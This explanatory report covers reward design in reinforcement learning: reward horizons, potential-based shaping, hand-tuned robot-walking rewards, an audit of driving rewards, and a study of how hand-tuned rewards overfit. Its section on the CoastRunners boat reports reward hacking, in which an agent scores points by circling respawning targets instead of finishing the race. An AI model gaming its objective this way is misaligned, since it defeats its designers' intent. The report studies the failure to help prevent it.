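The delay before an agent gets useful feedback can also explain how fast it learns. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, call this delay the reward horizon. Roughly, a task has a reward horizon of H if an agent on the optimal path can always identify the best next action from the rewards of the next H steps. The rewards must also be steady enough for the agent to tell the best plan from other plans without an enormous number of trials.

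One algorithm tries every plan of length H from each state it needs to learn about. The work this takes depends on the states a good policy is likely to visit, not on the total number of states in the environment. It also grows exponentially with H. In the seven-cell corridor with the sparse reward, H is 3, so there are 2³ = 8 plans to compare. With the start at cell 30 and the goal at cell 60, H is 30 and there are 2³⁰ plans, or about a billion. A hint that marks each step as right or wrong reduces H to 1, leaving 2 plans.

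The exponential learning time is specific to this algorithm. A random walker needs only 2,730 steps to find the goal in the long corridor. Laud and DeJong therefore also tested an ordinary Q-learner, on a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible in about 30 actions. They took a shaping function that had worked well in their earlier research and varied how often the robot received the shaping reward, each time giving it the average over the interval.

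| Hint given | Episodes until the robot walked 11 m on average |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Making the hint 15 times as frequent made learning about three times as fast. This supports the idea that shorter delays speed up learning, though much less steeply than the exponential relationship the theory predicts. Because the quality of the hint stayed the same, this tests the effect of delay more cleanly than comparing different reward functions would.

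Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measured the required foresight differently. They fixed a target policy and asked how far they could lower the discount factor before another policy became optimal. They call the lowest value that keeps the target policy optimal the "subjective discount". With a low value, even a short-sighted agent would prefer the right actions.

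They first generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit. Only about 5,000 made the target policy optimal. When a Q-learner trained on each of these for 10,000 steps, the number of steps on which it preferred the correct action varied widely. It tended to learn faster from rewards with a low subjective discount.

The second quantity they considered is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. A large gap is easier to detect from noisy estimates. Potential-based shaping can't change it, since Φ(s) lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Sowerby and his co-authors therefore searched among a different set of rewards. They used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, to solve

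maximise δ, subject to Q(s, π⁺(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ for every state s and every other action a

where π⁺ is the target policy. The inequality has to hold both at the environment's real discount factor and at a chosen lower one, and all rewards must lie between −1 and 1.

In the lava grid, the programme changed the step cost from the usual −0.04 to −0.0223 and the goal reward from 1 to 0.6119, and left the lava penalty at −1. Over 100,000 steps, the learner preferred the correct action 88,364 times, compared with 83,666 under the original textbook rewards, a gain of less than 6%. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, not the lowest possible one.

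The choice of reward made a larger difference in a chain of 60 states with the goal at one end, where a reward of −1 for each step worked much better than a reward of 1 for the goal alone. Müller and Kudenko show that subtracting 1 from every reward is equivalent to adding a constant potential of 1/(1 − γ), apart from the final step. By Wiewiora's result, with the chain's discount factor of 0.95, this is like starting every entry in the table at 20 when the most the agent can earn is 1. Untried actions then look better than tried ones, as with the hunger penalty in Boxes, which helps explain why the step penalty worked better. The exception for the final step matters if an episode can end in more than one way, because a step penalty can then give a quick failure a higher return than a slow success.

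Adding hints to the chain sometimes slowed learning. When Sowerby and his co-authors marked every third state as a subgoal and gave it −0.7, slightly better than the −1 for ordinary states, the agent learned more slowly than it did with no subgoals. Subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal sped up learning. A reward that gave feedback in every state but had an action gap near 0 performed badly, so how often a reward gives feedback is, by itself, a poor guide to how fast the agent will learn.

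### Which parts of the environment the agent can ignore

An agent without hints may have to visit every state at least once, however cleverly it explores. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved that a good hint can shrink the part of the environment that needs exploring. Their hint is a rough estimate Ṽ of the optimal values, and they assume that for some number β of at least 1,

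V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s

The closer β is to 1, the tighter the cap that the hint places on each state's true value.

They added the hint to UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by giving a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. The bonus is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries. Their version scales this bonus in proportion to Ṽ, so the agent spends less time on states that are unlikely to be worth much. It also caps the value estimate for each state at βṼ(s).

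The agent uses the cap to rule out states. Suppose it stands in the middle of a maze and has found a route on the right worth 0.8. If Ṽ is 0.25 everywhere on the left and β is 2, nothing on the left can be worth more than 0.5, so the agent can ignore that half. If β is 4, the cap is 1 and the agent has to search the left half too.

Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total return lost over T episodes compared with the optimal policy. Leaving out some detail, their bound has two parts:

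regret ≤ B log T + (regret of ordinary UCBVI on the states that remain)

B depends on the environment and on the quality of the hint. The second part grows with √T, much faster than log T, but it covers only the states that the hint could not rule out. The saving can be large when the hint rules out most of the environment, but the guarantee is hardly better than without a hint when it rules out nothing.

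This is one of the few results that quantify how much a hint should help. The method differs considerably from ordinary shaping, though, because the algorithm uses the hint to direct exploration and limit its estimates rather than simply adding it to the reward. The analysis also assumes a finite number of states and an agent that can count its visits to each one.

### Matching the reward to the learner

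These theories mostly treat the reward as fixed for the whole of training. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines a measure of how informative a reward R is for a particular learner at a particular moment. In its one-step form, the measure is

I(R) = Σₛ μᵀ(s) μᴸ(s) Σₐ πᴸ(a|s)² × [A(s, a) − average A] × [R(s, a) − average R]

- μᵀ(s) and μᴸ(s) describe how often the target policy and the learner visit state s.
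- πᴸ(a|s) is the probability that the learner currently takes action a in state s.
- A(s, a) is the return gained or lost, under the original reward, by taking action a once and then following the target policy.
- Both averages are over the learner's current choice of action in state s.

A reward scores highly if it is above average for actions that are better than average, in states that both the learner and the target policy visit. In a corridor cell where the learner goes right with probability p, the inner sum is 2p²(1 − p)² times the value lost by a wrong step times the reward for going right minus the reward for going left, with the subtraction done first. If only the size of the rewards is limited, the best choice is the maximum reward for going right and the minimum for going left. This is the "go right" reward from the start of the report.

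The factor 2p²(1 − p)² is 0.125 when the learner is undecided (p = 0.5) and 0.016 when it goes right nine times out of ten (p = 0.9). The same reward therefore becomes less informative as the learner improves, so the designer should then adjust rewards for states and actions where the learner is still unsure. In an example with several actions, the method first adjusts the reward for one very bad action, then adjusts the reward for the next one after the learner's policy has changed.

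The formula measures efficiency for one learner and one target policy. Generality doesn't enter into it.

### Somebody still has to know the way

The ideal potential is V*, but anyone who knows V* and how the environment responds to each action can pick the best action without any learning. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) calls the proposal circular for this reason. The other recipes have the same difficulty, because the linear programme and the informativeness measure both need the target policy as an input, and the regret bound needs an estimate that bounds V* in every state.

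A rough approximation can be enough. In Ng, Harada and Russell's first grid, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the number of steps to the goal as the distance divided by 0.8 and used the negative of this number as the potential. According to Adamczyk and colleagues, potentials of this kind greatly improved training in grids. In another of Ng, Harada and Russell's grids, the agent had to collect four numbered flags before going to the goal. Distance was no longer a good guide, so they wrote a new potential that counted the flags. The same theorem applied to both grids, but they needed a potential specific to each task.

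Adamczyk and colleagues tried to remove this work by using the agent's own current value estimate, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. They tested the method on 40 Atari video games with a neural-network version of Q-learning. Compared with ordinary training, the score improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in 6. The typical score rose from 45% to 60% of the human level. The game-by-game figures are probably too optimistic, because they use the best of six values of η, chosen separately for each game from five runs. The best value overall was about 2. They proved convergence only for η up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is 0.005 at the discount factor γ they used, so the proof doesn't cover the value that worked best.

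A potential that changes during training also falls outside the original theorem, since hints calculated with different versions of Φ no longer cancel. Müller and Kudenko cite a proof that the optimal policies can survive such changes, though the hints are then no longer equivalent to a choice of initial values. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in most current systems the hints do change during training, as value estimates improve, novelty wears off and human feedback shifts. He considers the relationship between the speed of these changes and the stability of learning unresolved.

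Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, proposed that an agent learn its hints from a series of easier, related tasks. This also avoids writing the hints by hand, if such tasks exist.

Without such help, the designer has to invent a potential for each task, check that its scale and starting values suit the learner, and make sure it is 0 wherever an episode can end. The shaping then leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but learning may be faster, slower or too slow to finish. Gupta and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping. In most applications, they write hints from their knowledge of the task, with no guarantee that the hints leave the optimal policy unchanged.

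## How do engineers write and tune reward functions by hand?

Most hand-written rewards are weighted sums. The engineer chooses the quantities that matter, writes a formula φ for each, multiplies it by a weight w and adds up the results:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Terms with positive weights act as rewards and those with negative weights as penalties. The agent receives only the total, so the weights determine how much it should give up on one term to improve another.

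### Anatomy of a walking reward

*HORIZON* (2026), a paper on training legged robots, lists fourteen reward terms for a robot that must follow speed commands. The last column gives the usual purpose of such terms, much as *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025) explains them for a similar reward.

| Term | What it measures | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | Match with the commanded speed | 1.25 | Go where the command points |
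| Yaw velocity | Match with the commanded turning rate | 1.25 | Turn on command |
| Vertical velocity | Its square | −2.0 | Avoid bouncing |
| Roll and pitch velocity | Sum of squares | −0.05 | Avoid rocking |
| Flat orientation | Squared tilt of the body | −2.5 | Stay level |
| Base height | Squared distance from a target height | −5.0 | Avoid crouching |
| Feet air time | Seconds each foot is in the air, minus 0.5 | 0.2 | Step, don't shuffle |
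| Hip deviation | Distance from the default angles | −0.4 | Keep a normal stance |
| Thigh and calf deviation | Distance from the default angles | −0.04 | The same, less strictly |
| Action rate | Squared change between successive actions | −0.02 | Move smoothly |
| Action smoothness | Normalised change between successive actions | −0.02 | Move smoothly |
| Joint power | Power per unit of mass | −0.00002 | Save energy |
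| Torque | Normalised square | −0.0002 | Spare the motors |
| Joint acceleration | Normalised square | −0.00000025 | Avoid jerks |

Only the first two terms describe the task. Both have the form exp(−error²/σ²), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) sets σ to 0.5. A robot commanded to walk at 1 m/s then earns 1.25 per step at exactly that speed, 1.07 at 0.8 m/s and 0.02 if it stands still.

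The other twelve terms mostly describe how to walk. When *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot without such terms, using only the main reward, the robot's body tilted by more than 30 degrees.

A term's weight doesn't reliably indicate its importance, because the terms have different units. Base height has the largest weight in the table, but a body 10 cm too low reduces the reward by only 5 × 0.1² = 0.05, while a tilt of 30 degrees reduces it by 0.63. The two smoothness terms also overlap, so neither weight alone measures how strongly the reward favours smooth movement.

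### Why changing one weight means training again

Suppose the robot has discovered two gaits for a command of 1 m/s. One reaches full speed but tilts the body by 20 degrees. The other keeps the body level but reaches only 0.7 m/s. Counting only the speed and tilt terms, with σ = 0.5, the two gaits earn this much per step:

| Speed weight | Tilt weight | Fast, tilted gait | Slow, level gait |
|---|---|---|---|
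| 1.25 | −2.5 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 1.25 | −5.0 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 2.5 | −5.0 | 1.92 | 1.74 |

Doubling the tilt penalty makes the slow gait earn more reward than the fast one. Doubling the speed weight as well puts the fast gait ahead again, because only the ratios between weights affect which policy is best. Changing one weight therefore changes how much that term matters relative to all the others.

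Nobody knows beforehand which gaits a real robot will discover or how large a penalty each one will incur from the other twelve reward terms. To see what a new weight does, the engineer has to train a new policy and watch it.

Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, published an unusually full log of this process. They tuned the reward of a simulated four-legged robot on rough ground over more than 70 experiments. An AI agent chose and ran most of the experiments, while a person set the general direction. The task metric was the velocity error, the gap between the robot's actual and commanded velocity. These are four of the later runs:

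| Setting | Total reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| Best setting | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| Weights for following commands about 14% higher | 174.1 | 0.282 |
| Weight for a regular diagonal gait cut from 0.5 to 0.25 | 151.1 | 0.272 |
| Penalty for uneven steps cut from 6 to 4 | 153.0 | 0.266 |

Raising the weights for following commands made the robot follow commands less accurately. The total reward still rose by 13.5%, almost exactly as much as the weights, so an engineer who judged the runs by total reward would have picked the less accurate one.

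In the log, the effect of a weight also depended on the other weights. In an early run, the penalties for wrong height and for tilt both had a weight of −10, and there was a heavy penalty on contact forces. The robot's body hit the ground in every episode. Four rounds of experiments later, the best setting so far also had both weights at −10, but with stronger rewards for following commands and a much smaller contact penalty.

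The early failure probably happened because the penalties outweighed the rewards, so the robot scored higher by falling quickly than by staying up. To guard against this, *Bridging the Gap* penalizes a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, by 200 for ending an episode early, and other reward functions add a small reward for every step without a fall.

Khandelwal and Gupta's conclusion that they searched the possible settings thoroughly seems too strong. The values they list for five groups of weights allow 1,008 combinations, but they did only 70-odd runs, many of them to diagnose simulator crashes. Repeats of the best setting gave the same error to three decimal places, so they probably shared a random seed. If so, the repeats give little evidence about whether a difference as small as 0.003 is luck.

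Engineers reduce the work of tuning by copying reward terms and weights from earlier papers. *HORIZON*, *Bridging the Gap* (for its four-legged robots) and *BeamDojo* (2025), which trains a humanoid, all use a weight of −2.0 for vertical velocity and −0.05 for roll and pitch velocity. *BeamDojo* takes most of its reward terms from earlier papers. Other weights change with the robot. *Bridging the Gap* gives turning half the weight of linear speed for the four-legged robots and twice the weight for the G1. Its torque penalty on the G1's knees and ankles is about 1,300 times smaller than the one for the four-legged robots.

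### How much work does it take?

Few published figures show how much work hand-tuning takes. *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) describes setting up a learning system as time-consuming work that requires considerable experience and repeated experiments. This matches what practitioners report, but it isn't a measurement. Khandelwal and Gupta's log records the number of runs for one robot, but it doesn't include human hours or a human-led project for comparison.

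The time each training run takes is easier to establish, and for walking robots it has fallen sharply. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes on a single graphics card. At that speed, 70 runs would take 17.5 hours. Someone still has to judge each result and decide what to change, and hardly anyone seems to have measured how long that takes.

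### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

A reward can pass every test its designer thinks of and still contain a serious error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for such errors in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. They included every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues that focus on driving. They studied ten of these closely, chosen arbitrarily by their own account, and asked the authors for missing details.

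They applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a flaw, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What it looks for | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Hints about behaviour, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | A worse trip with a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
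| Risk tolerance | Acceptance of too many crashes | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that pays | A racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that the reward ignores | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms for one outcome | A collision penalty plus a repair-cost penalty |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until the agent performs well | All 8 author groups who described their process |
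| Incomplete description | Missing reward, discount factor, ending conditions or step length | 9 of the 10 papers |

The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, can give a car a higher return for crashing than for staying parked. It adds 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so the penalty for destroying the car equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. It also subtracts 2 for swerving completely out of the lane. Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 501 for a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route, against 0 for a car that never moves.

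A safe arrival earns 1,003, so the best policy is still to arrive safely whenever the car can. The error matters when the car can't arrive safely, for example in a storm or with a half-trained policy, because setting off and crashing earns more than staying at home.

### How many crashes is a trip worth?

Two of the nine rewards ranked staying parked above a crash that was sure to happen. For these two, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving becomes no better than staying parked. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2-second step.

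- A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A car that crashes halfway has used 10 steps, so its return is −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- A car that doesn't move until the 20-second limit uses 100 steps, for a return of −1.

If p is the share of attempts that succeed, driving and waiting are equally good when

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

This gives p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. The crossing is roughly 20 metres long and a crash happens halfway, so the car covers (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 km per collision. Any policy that drives more than about 110 metres per crash has a higher expected return than one that stays put.

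The calculation leaves out discounting, although the original agent trained with γ = 0.99. Including it raises the break-even point from about five successful crossings per crash to about seven, which hardly changes the conclusion. The time limit has a larger effect. For intersections with a blocked view, the same researchers allowed 60 seconds, so waiting until time runs out brings a total penalty of 3 instead of 1. With the same crossing time, the break-even point falls to fewer than two successful crossings per crash. The reward therefore makes crossing worthwhile at a higher crash rate where the driver can see less, even though the collision penalty is the same.

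The other reward had a break-even point of about 1 km per collision, the strictest of the nine. A car crashing at that rate would still crash about 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. Matching that estimate at the intersection would require a collision penalty of about −180,000 instead of −10.

Small penalties have a practical purpose. Early in training the agent crashes constantly, and with a penalty of −180,000 it would quickly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but object to defining the task with too small a penalty. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

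The audit's ten papers were not chosen at random, and one concerned a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The returns depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but most of the errors are far too large for different assumptions to remove. The trained cars drove in research settings, so the audit shows what their rewards permitted, not crashes on public roads.

Knox and colleagues worry mainly that a reward tuned by trial and error for one algorithm and one length of training may not suit any others. Booth and colleagues later tested this and surveyed practitioners about their habits. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for hints kept separate from the task's true reward, and for correcting the reward when watching an agent changes the designer's idea of good behaviour.

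They also propose setting the weights without tuning, by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. This would determine how to weigh crashes against delays, but the designer would still have to define each outcome, and even progress is hard to define. If the reward is proportional to the fraction of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

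### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of reward hacking in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress round the course. OpenAI used this score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

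The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) traces the behaviour to the points for targets, which it treats as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The points came with the game, but they looked as helpful as a hint written by an engineer, because a boat that follows the course hits targets as it advances. However, the targets reappear, so the boat could keep scoring by circling the lagoon. If each target had given points only once, circling would have earned nothing after the first lap. The lack of a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions also mattered.

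Knox and colleagues' test for loopholes would have caught this if the designer had thought of the lagoon, but the agent found it first. In the test, the designer estimates the return for an episode with the suspicious behaviour and for the same episode without it. If the return is higher with the behaviour, the reward function is faulty.

### The case for writing rewards by hand

The *HORIZON* reward would also fail by the standards of the driving audit. Most of its terms are hints with no guarantee, and at least two are redundant. Engineers still write rewards like it, for good reasons.

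Hand-written reward terms take little compute because each is a line or two of arithmetic on quantities the simulator has already calculated. This matters when thousands of simulated robots train at once and each needs a reward at every step.

Hand-written rewards are also readable. In Khandelwal and Gupta's best run, following the commanded speed contributed about 6 units, turning correctly about 2.7, and contact forces about −0.4, while the penalties for tilt and wrong height were close to 0. An engineer can see from these numbers that the robot is earning its reward by walking as instructed. In the early runs, the researchers could see from the same breakdown that penalties were cancelling almost everything the robot earned, so they knew what to correct. The driving audit also depended on readability, which let Knox and colleagues find most of the faults with pencil-and-paper calculations,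 without having to train a car.

Hand-written rewards have produced working robots. Seo and colleagues found that rewards for humanoid walking often have more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune and the resulting policies fragile, so they used fewer than ten. Their robot earns reward for following the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its feet to a suitable height and not falling. Penalties discourage extreme poses, crossed or badly angled feet, a leaning torso and abrupt changes of action. All the penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up longer, so they don't overwhelm it early in training.

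Seo and colleagues used nearly the same reward terms to train two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, with three learning algorithms, and they transferred policies to the real robots. This is good evidence that a short hand-written reward can be enough and can suit more than one robot. It is weaker evidence that short rewards are better than long ones, because the team also tuned the learning algorithms carefully and didn't train the same robots with a 20-term reward for comparison.

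Trial and error also suits walking, because a robot that limps or falls will do it within seconds, and the engineer can then change a weight and try again. A self-driving car that crashes once every 1,000 km could get through an afternoon of tests without crashing, even if its reward penalised crashes far too lightly.

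## Does a hand-tuned reward still work with another algorithm or in another setting?

An engineer who tunes a reward by trial and error sees how it performs with only one algorithm, one group of settings and usually one environment. Booth and colleagues tested what happens when these change. They tried thousands of rewards in a small simulated world, watched 30 experts design rewards for the same world, and surveyed 24 practitioners about their most recent projects.

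In the survey, 22 of the 24 respondents had refined their reward by trial and error, and 15 had started from a reward someone else had written. When the agent's behaviour stopped improving, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings, so reward and algorithm often change during the same project. The sample was small and came from two large companies and two universities.

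### The Hungry-Thirsty grid

The simulated world was a version of Hungry-Thirsty, the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues had used alongside Boxes. Food is in one random corner, water is in another, and walls block some moves. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Each episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. After it drinks, it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

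A reward function here is a list of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The metric can itself serve as a reward, [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer who wants to encourage drinking can raise b. The reward can't depend on the agent's location, so it leaves less room for over-tuning than most real rewards do.

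### What counts as overfitting

Booth and colleagues call a reward r₁ overfitted to a group of learning setups D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which both of these hold:

𝔼[M | r₁, D₁] > 𝔼[M | r₂, D₁]

𝔼[M | r₁, D] < 𝔼[M | r₂, D]

M is the trained agent's score on the task metric, D₁ contains the setups the designer used for tuning, and D is the wider range of setups in which the reward should work. A reward is overfitted if it leads to a higher M than an alternative reward on D₁ but a lower M across D. The idea comes from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training data well and do badly on new data.

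Whether a reward is overfitted depends on the choice of D. An engineer who will use only one algorithm can ignore failures with the others. The definition also sets no minimum for the two differences, so a reward can count as overfitted even when they are trivial. The size of the differences therefore matters more than whether they exist.

### Thousands of rewards, different settings

In the first experiment, each of the four numbers could take nine values between −1 and 1. Booth and colleagues removed rewards that plainly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learners with each reward for 2,000 episodes and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. The score was the total number of well-fed steps throughout training, so slow learning and bad final behaviour both lowered it.

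One of the best rewards at γ = 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], which is almost the reward that Singh and colleagues' search had picked for this grid. In a retest with 1,000 new agents it averaged about 99,000. With γ = 0.5 it averaged about 10,000. (These averages, and the retest averages below, are midpoints of the ranges that Booth and colleagues report.)

The collapse happens because γ = 0.5 discounts future meals too heavily to make drinking worthwhile. An agent that stays hungry and thirsty forever gets −0.05 per step, for a return of −0.1. If it drinks, it gets −0.1 per step until it eats. In the easiest layout of a 4-by-4 grid, the food is three moves from the water, so the rewards for drinking and walking add up to −0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = −0.19. The meals that follow are worth about 1, but discounting over four steps reduces this to 0.06. The return from drinking is therefore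 −0.13, so a thirsty agent does better never to drink, and it never eats again. At γ = 0.99, the wait barely reduces the value of the meals, and drinking is clearly worthwhile.

Other rewards failed at the higher discount factor instead. With [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], the average was about 94,000 at γ = 0.8 and 13,000 at γ = 0.99. This is probably because an endless run of −1 has a return of −5 at the lower discount factor and −100 at the higher one, and values with larger magnitudes take longer to learn.

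### Four algorithms

In the second experiment, Booth and colleagues varied the algorithm. They used Q-learning, DDQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning), and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly while also estimating values. The last three all use neural networks and take minutes to train per agent, so the experiment tested only 107 rewards. These rewards came from the expert study described below, and all were correct in the easy layouts.

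The most striking example was the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], which scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over 5,000 episodes, or a million steps. The A2C agents trained with it almost never ate.

These two scores exaggerate the difference, because Booth and colleagues picked the reward for its extreme result and luck can strongly affect the results of only ten runs. When they ran 30 more trials, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, which is still a large difference, about ninefold.

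To see how common such reversals are, they ranked all the rewards in each setup and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Apart from a correction for ties, τ is the share of reward pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

| Setups compared | Number of rewards | τ |
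|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

A value of 0.07 means that the two setups agree on about 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The highest value, 0.25, is for two closely related algorithms, and even they agree on only about 62%.

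Some of this disagreement must be noise, because each score is an average of ten erratic runs. None of the ten comparisons is between a setup and a repeat of itself, which would show how high τ can get despite that noise. Each algorithm was also tested with only one group of settings, so a reward may have failed because its values were too large for that learning rate. The low correlations are good evidence that a reward's rank in one setup is a poor guide to its rank in another, but weaker evidence that the algorithm itself is the cause.

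### The reward that transferred best

The retests also contain a more encouraging result. The best reward at γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.05 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. Booth and colleagues tested it against the winners from the other setups, with 1,000 agents for each:

| Setup | Winner of the original search in that setup | Winner's average | Average of [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
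| γ = 0.8 | [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 88,000 | 107,000 |
| γ = 0.5 | [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 99,000 | 101,000 |
| Learning rate 0.25 | [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 77,000 | 54,000 |

At both of the other discount factors, the reward chosen at γ = 0.99 did at least as well as the reward that had won the first round, probably partly by luck. The γ = 0.99 reward is the task metric on a different scale, because it gives 0.5 when the agent is fed and −0.05 when it is hungry, whether or not it is thirsty. The unscaled metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C.

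In this grid, the rewards that worked in several setups tended to be the ones without hints, though even these were sensitive to the setup, as the result for the higher learning rate shows. The grid also favours such rewards, because an agent that wanders about will find food fairly soon. In a task where success is much rarer, an agent might learn nothing from the plain metric in any setup.

### Thirty experts

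Booth and colleagues then recruited 30 people from four US universities: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had either worked with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry-Thirsty, and could watch the trained agents and plots of the true metric. Each participant earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 used a 6-by-6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a 4-by-4 grid.

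Even in this tiny world, many of the final rewards described the wrong task. Booth and colleagues checked them with value iteration, which computes the best policy directly, so poor learning can't explain the failures. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) led to a policy that scored as well on the true metric as the best possible policy, but only 14 (47%) did when they were in opposite corners.

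For example, participant P25 ranked the four states by how good they seemed. Being neither hungry nor thirsty got 1, and being both got −1. Avoiding thirst seemed better than avoiding hunger, so being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever.

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, as in the hardest 4-by-4 layout. Ignoring discounting, a round trip earns this much:

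- Nine steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7.
- Ten steps of eating on average, with thirst returning on the last: 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65.
- Nine steps back, hungry and thirsty: −9.
- One drink: 0.3.

The trip for food earns a total of 2.65 over 29 steps, while drinking for 29 steps earns 8.7. This comparison makes the trip look better than it is, because it assumes that the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty, which happens only 39% of the time.

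P25's ranking is compatible with the task. The reward [−0.03, −0.01, −0.02, 1] ranks the four states in the same order, but with it the round trip earns 8.61 and drinking earns −0.29. P25's mistake was giving a positive reward to a state that the agent can stay in indefinitely without doing the task. The agent adds up its rewards, so how long it can stay in a state matters as much as how good that state is.

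Most of the experts (83%) reasoned like P25 at some point, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this reasoning the main cause of the invalid rewards. The CARLA reward in the driving audit had a similar problem, since each term looked sensible but the totals were wrong.

The experts also added hints that the algorithms didn't need. All the available algorithms could learn from the reward [0, 0, 1, 1], yet 97% of participants shaped their reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

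### Did the experts overfit?

Booth and colleagues trained DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings on every reward that participants had tried. They counted a participant as overfitting if one of the discarded rewards beat the final choice by more than 20,000 with at least one of the three algorithms, which amounts to four extra well-fed steps per 200-step episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit by this definition. P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

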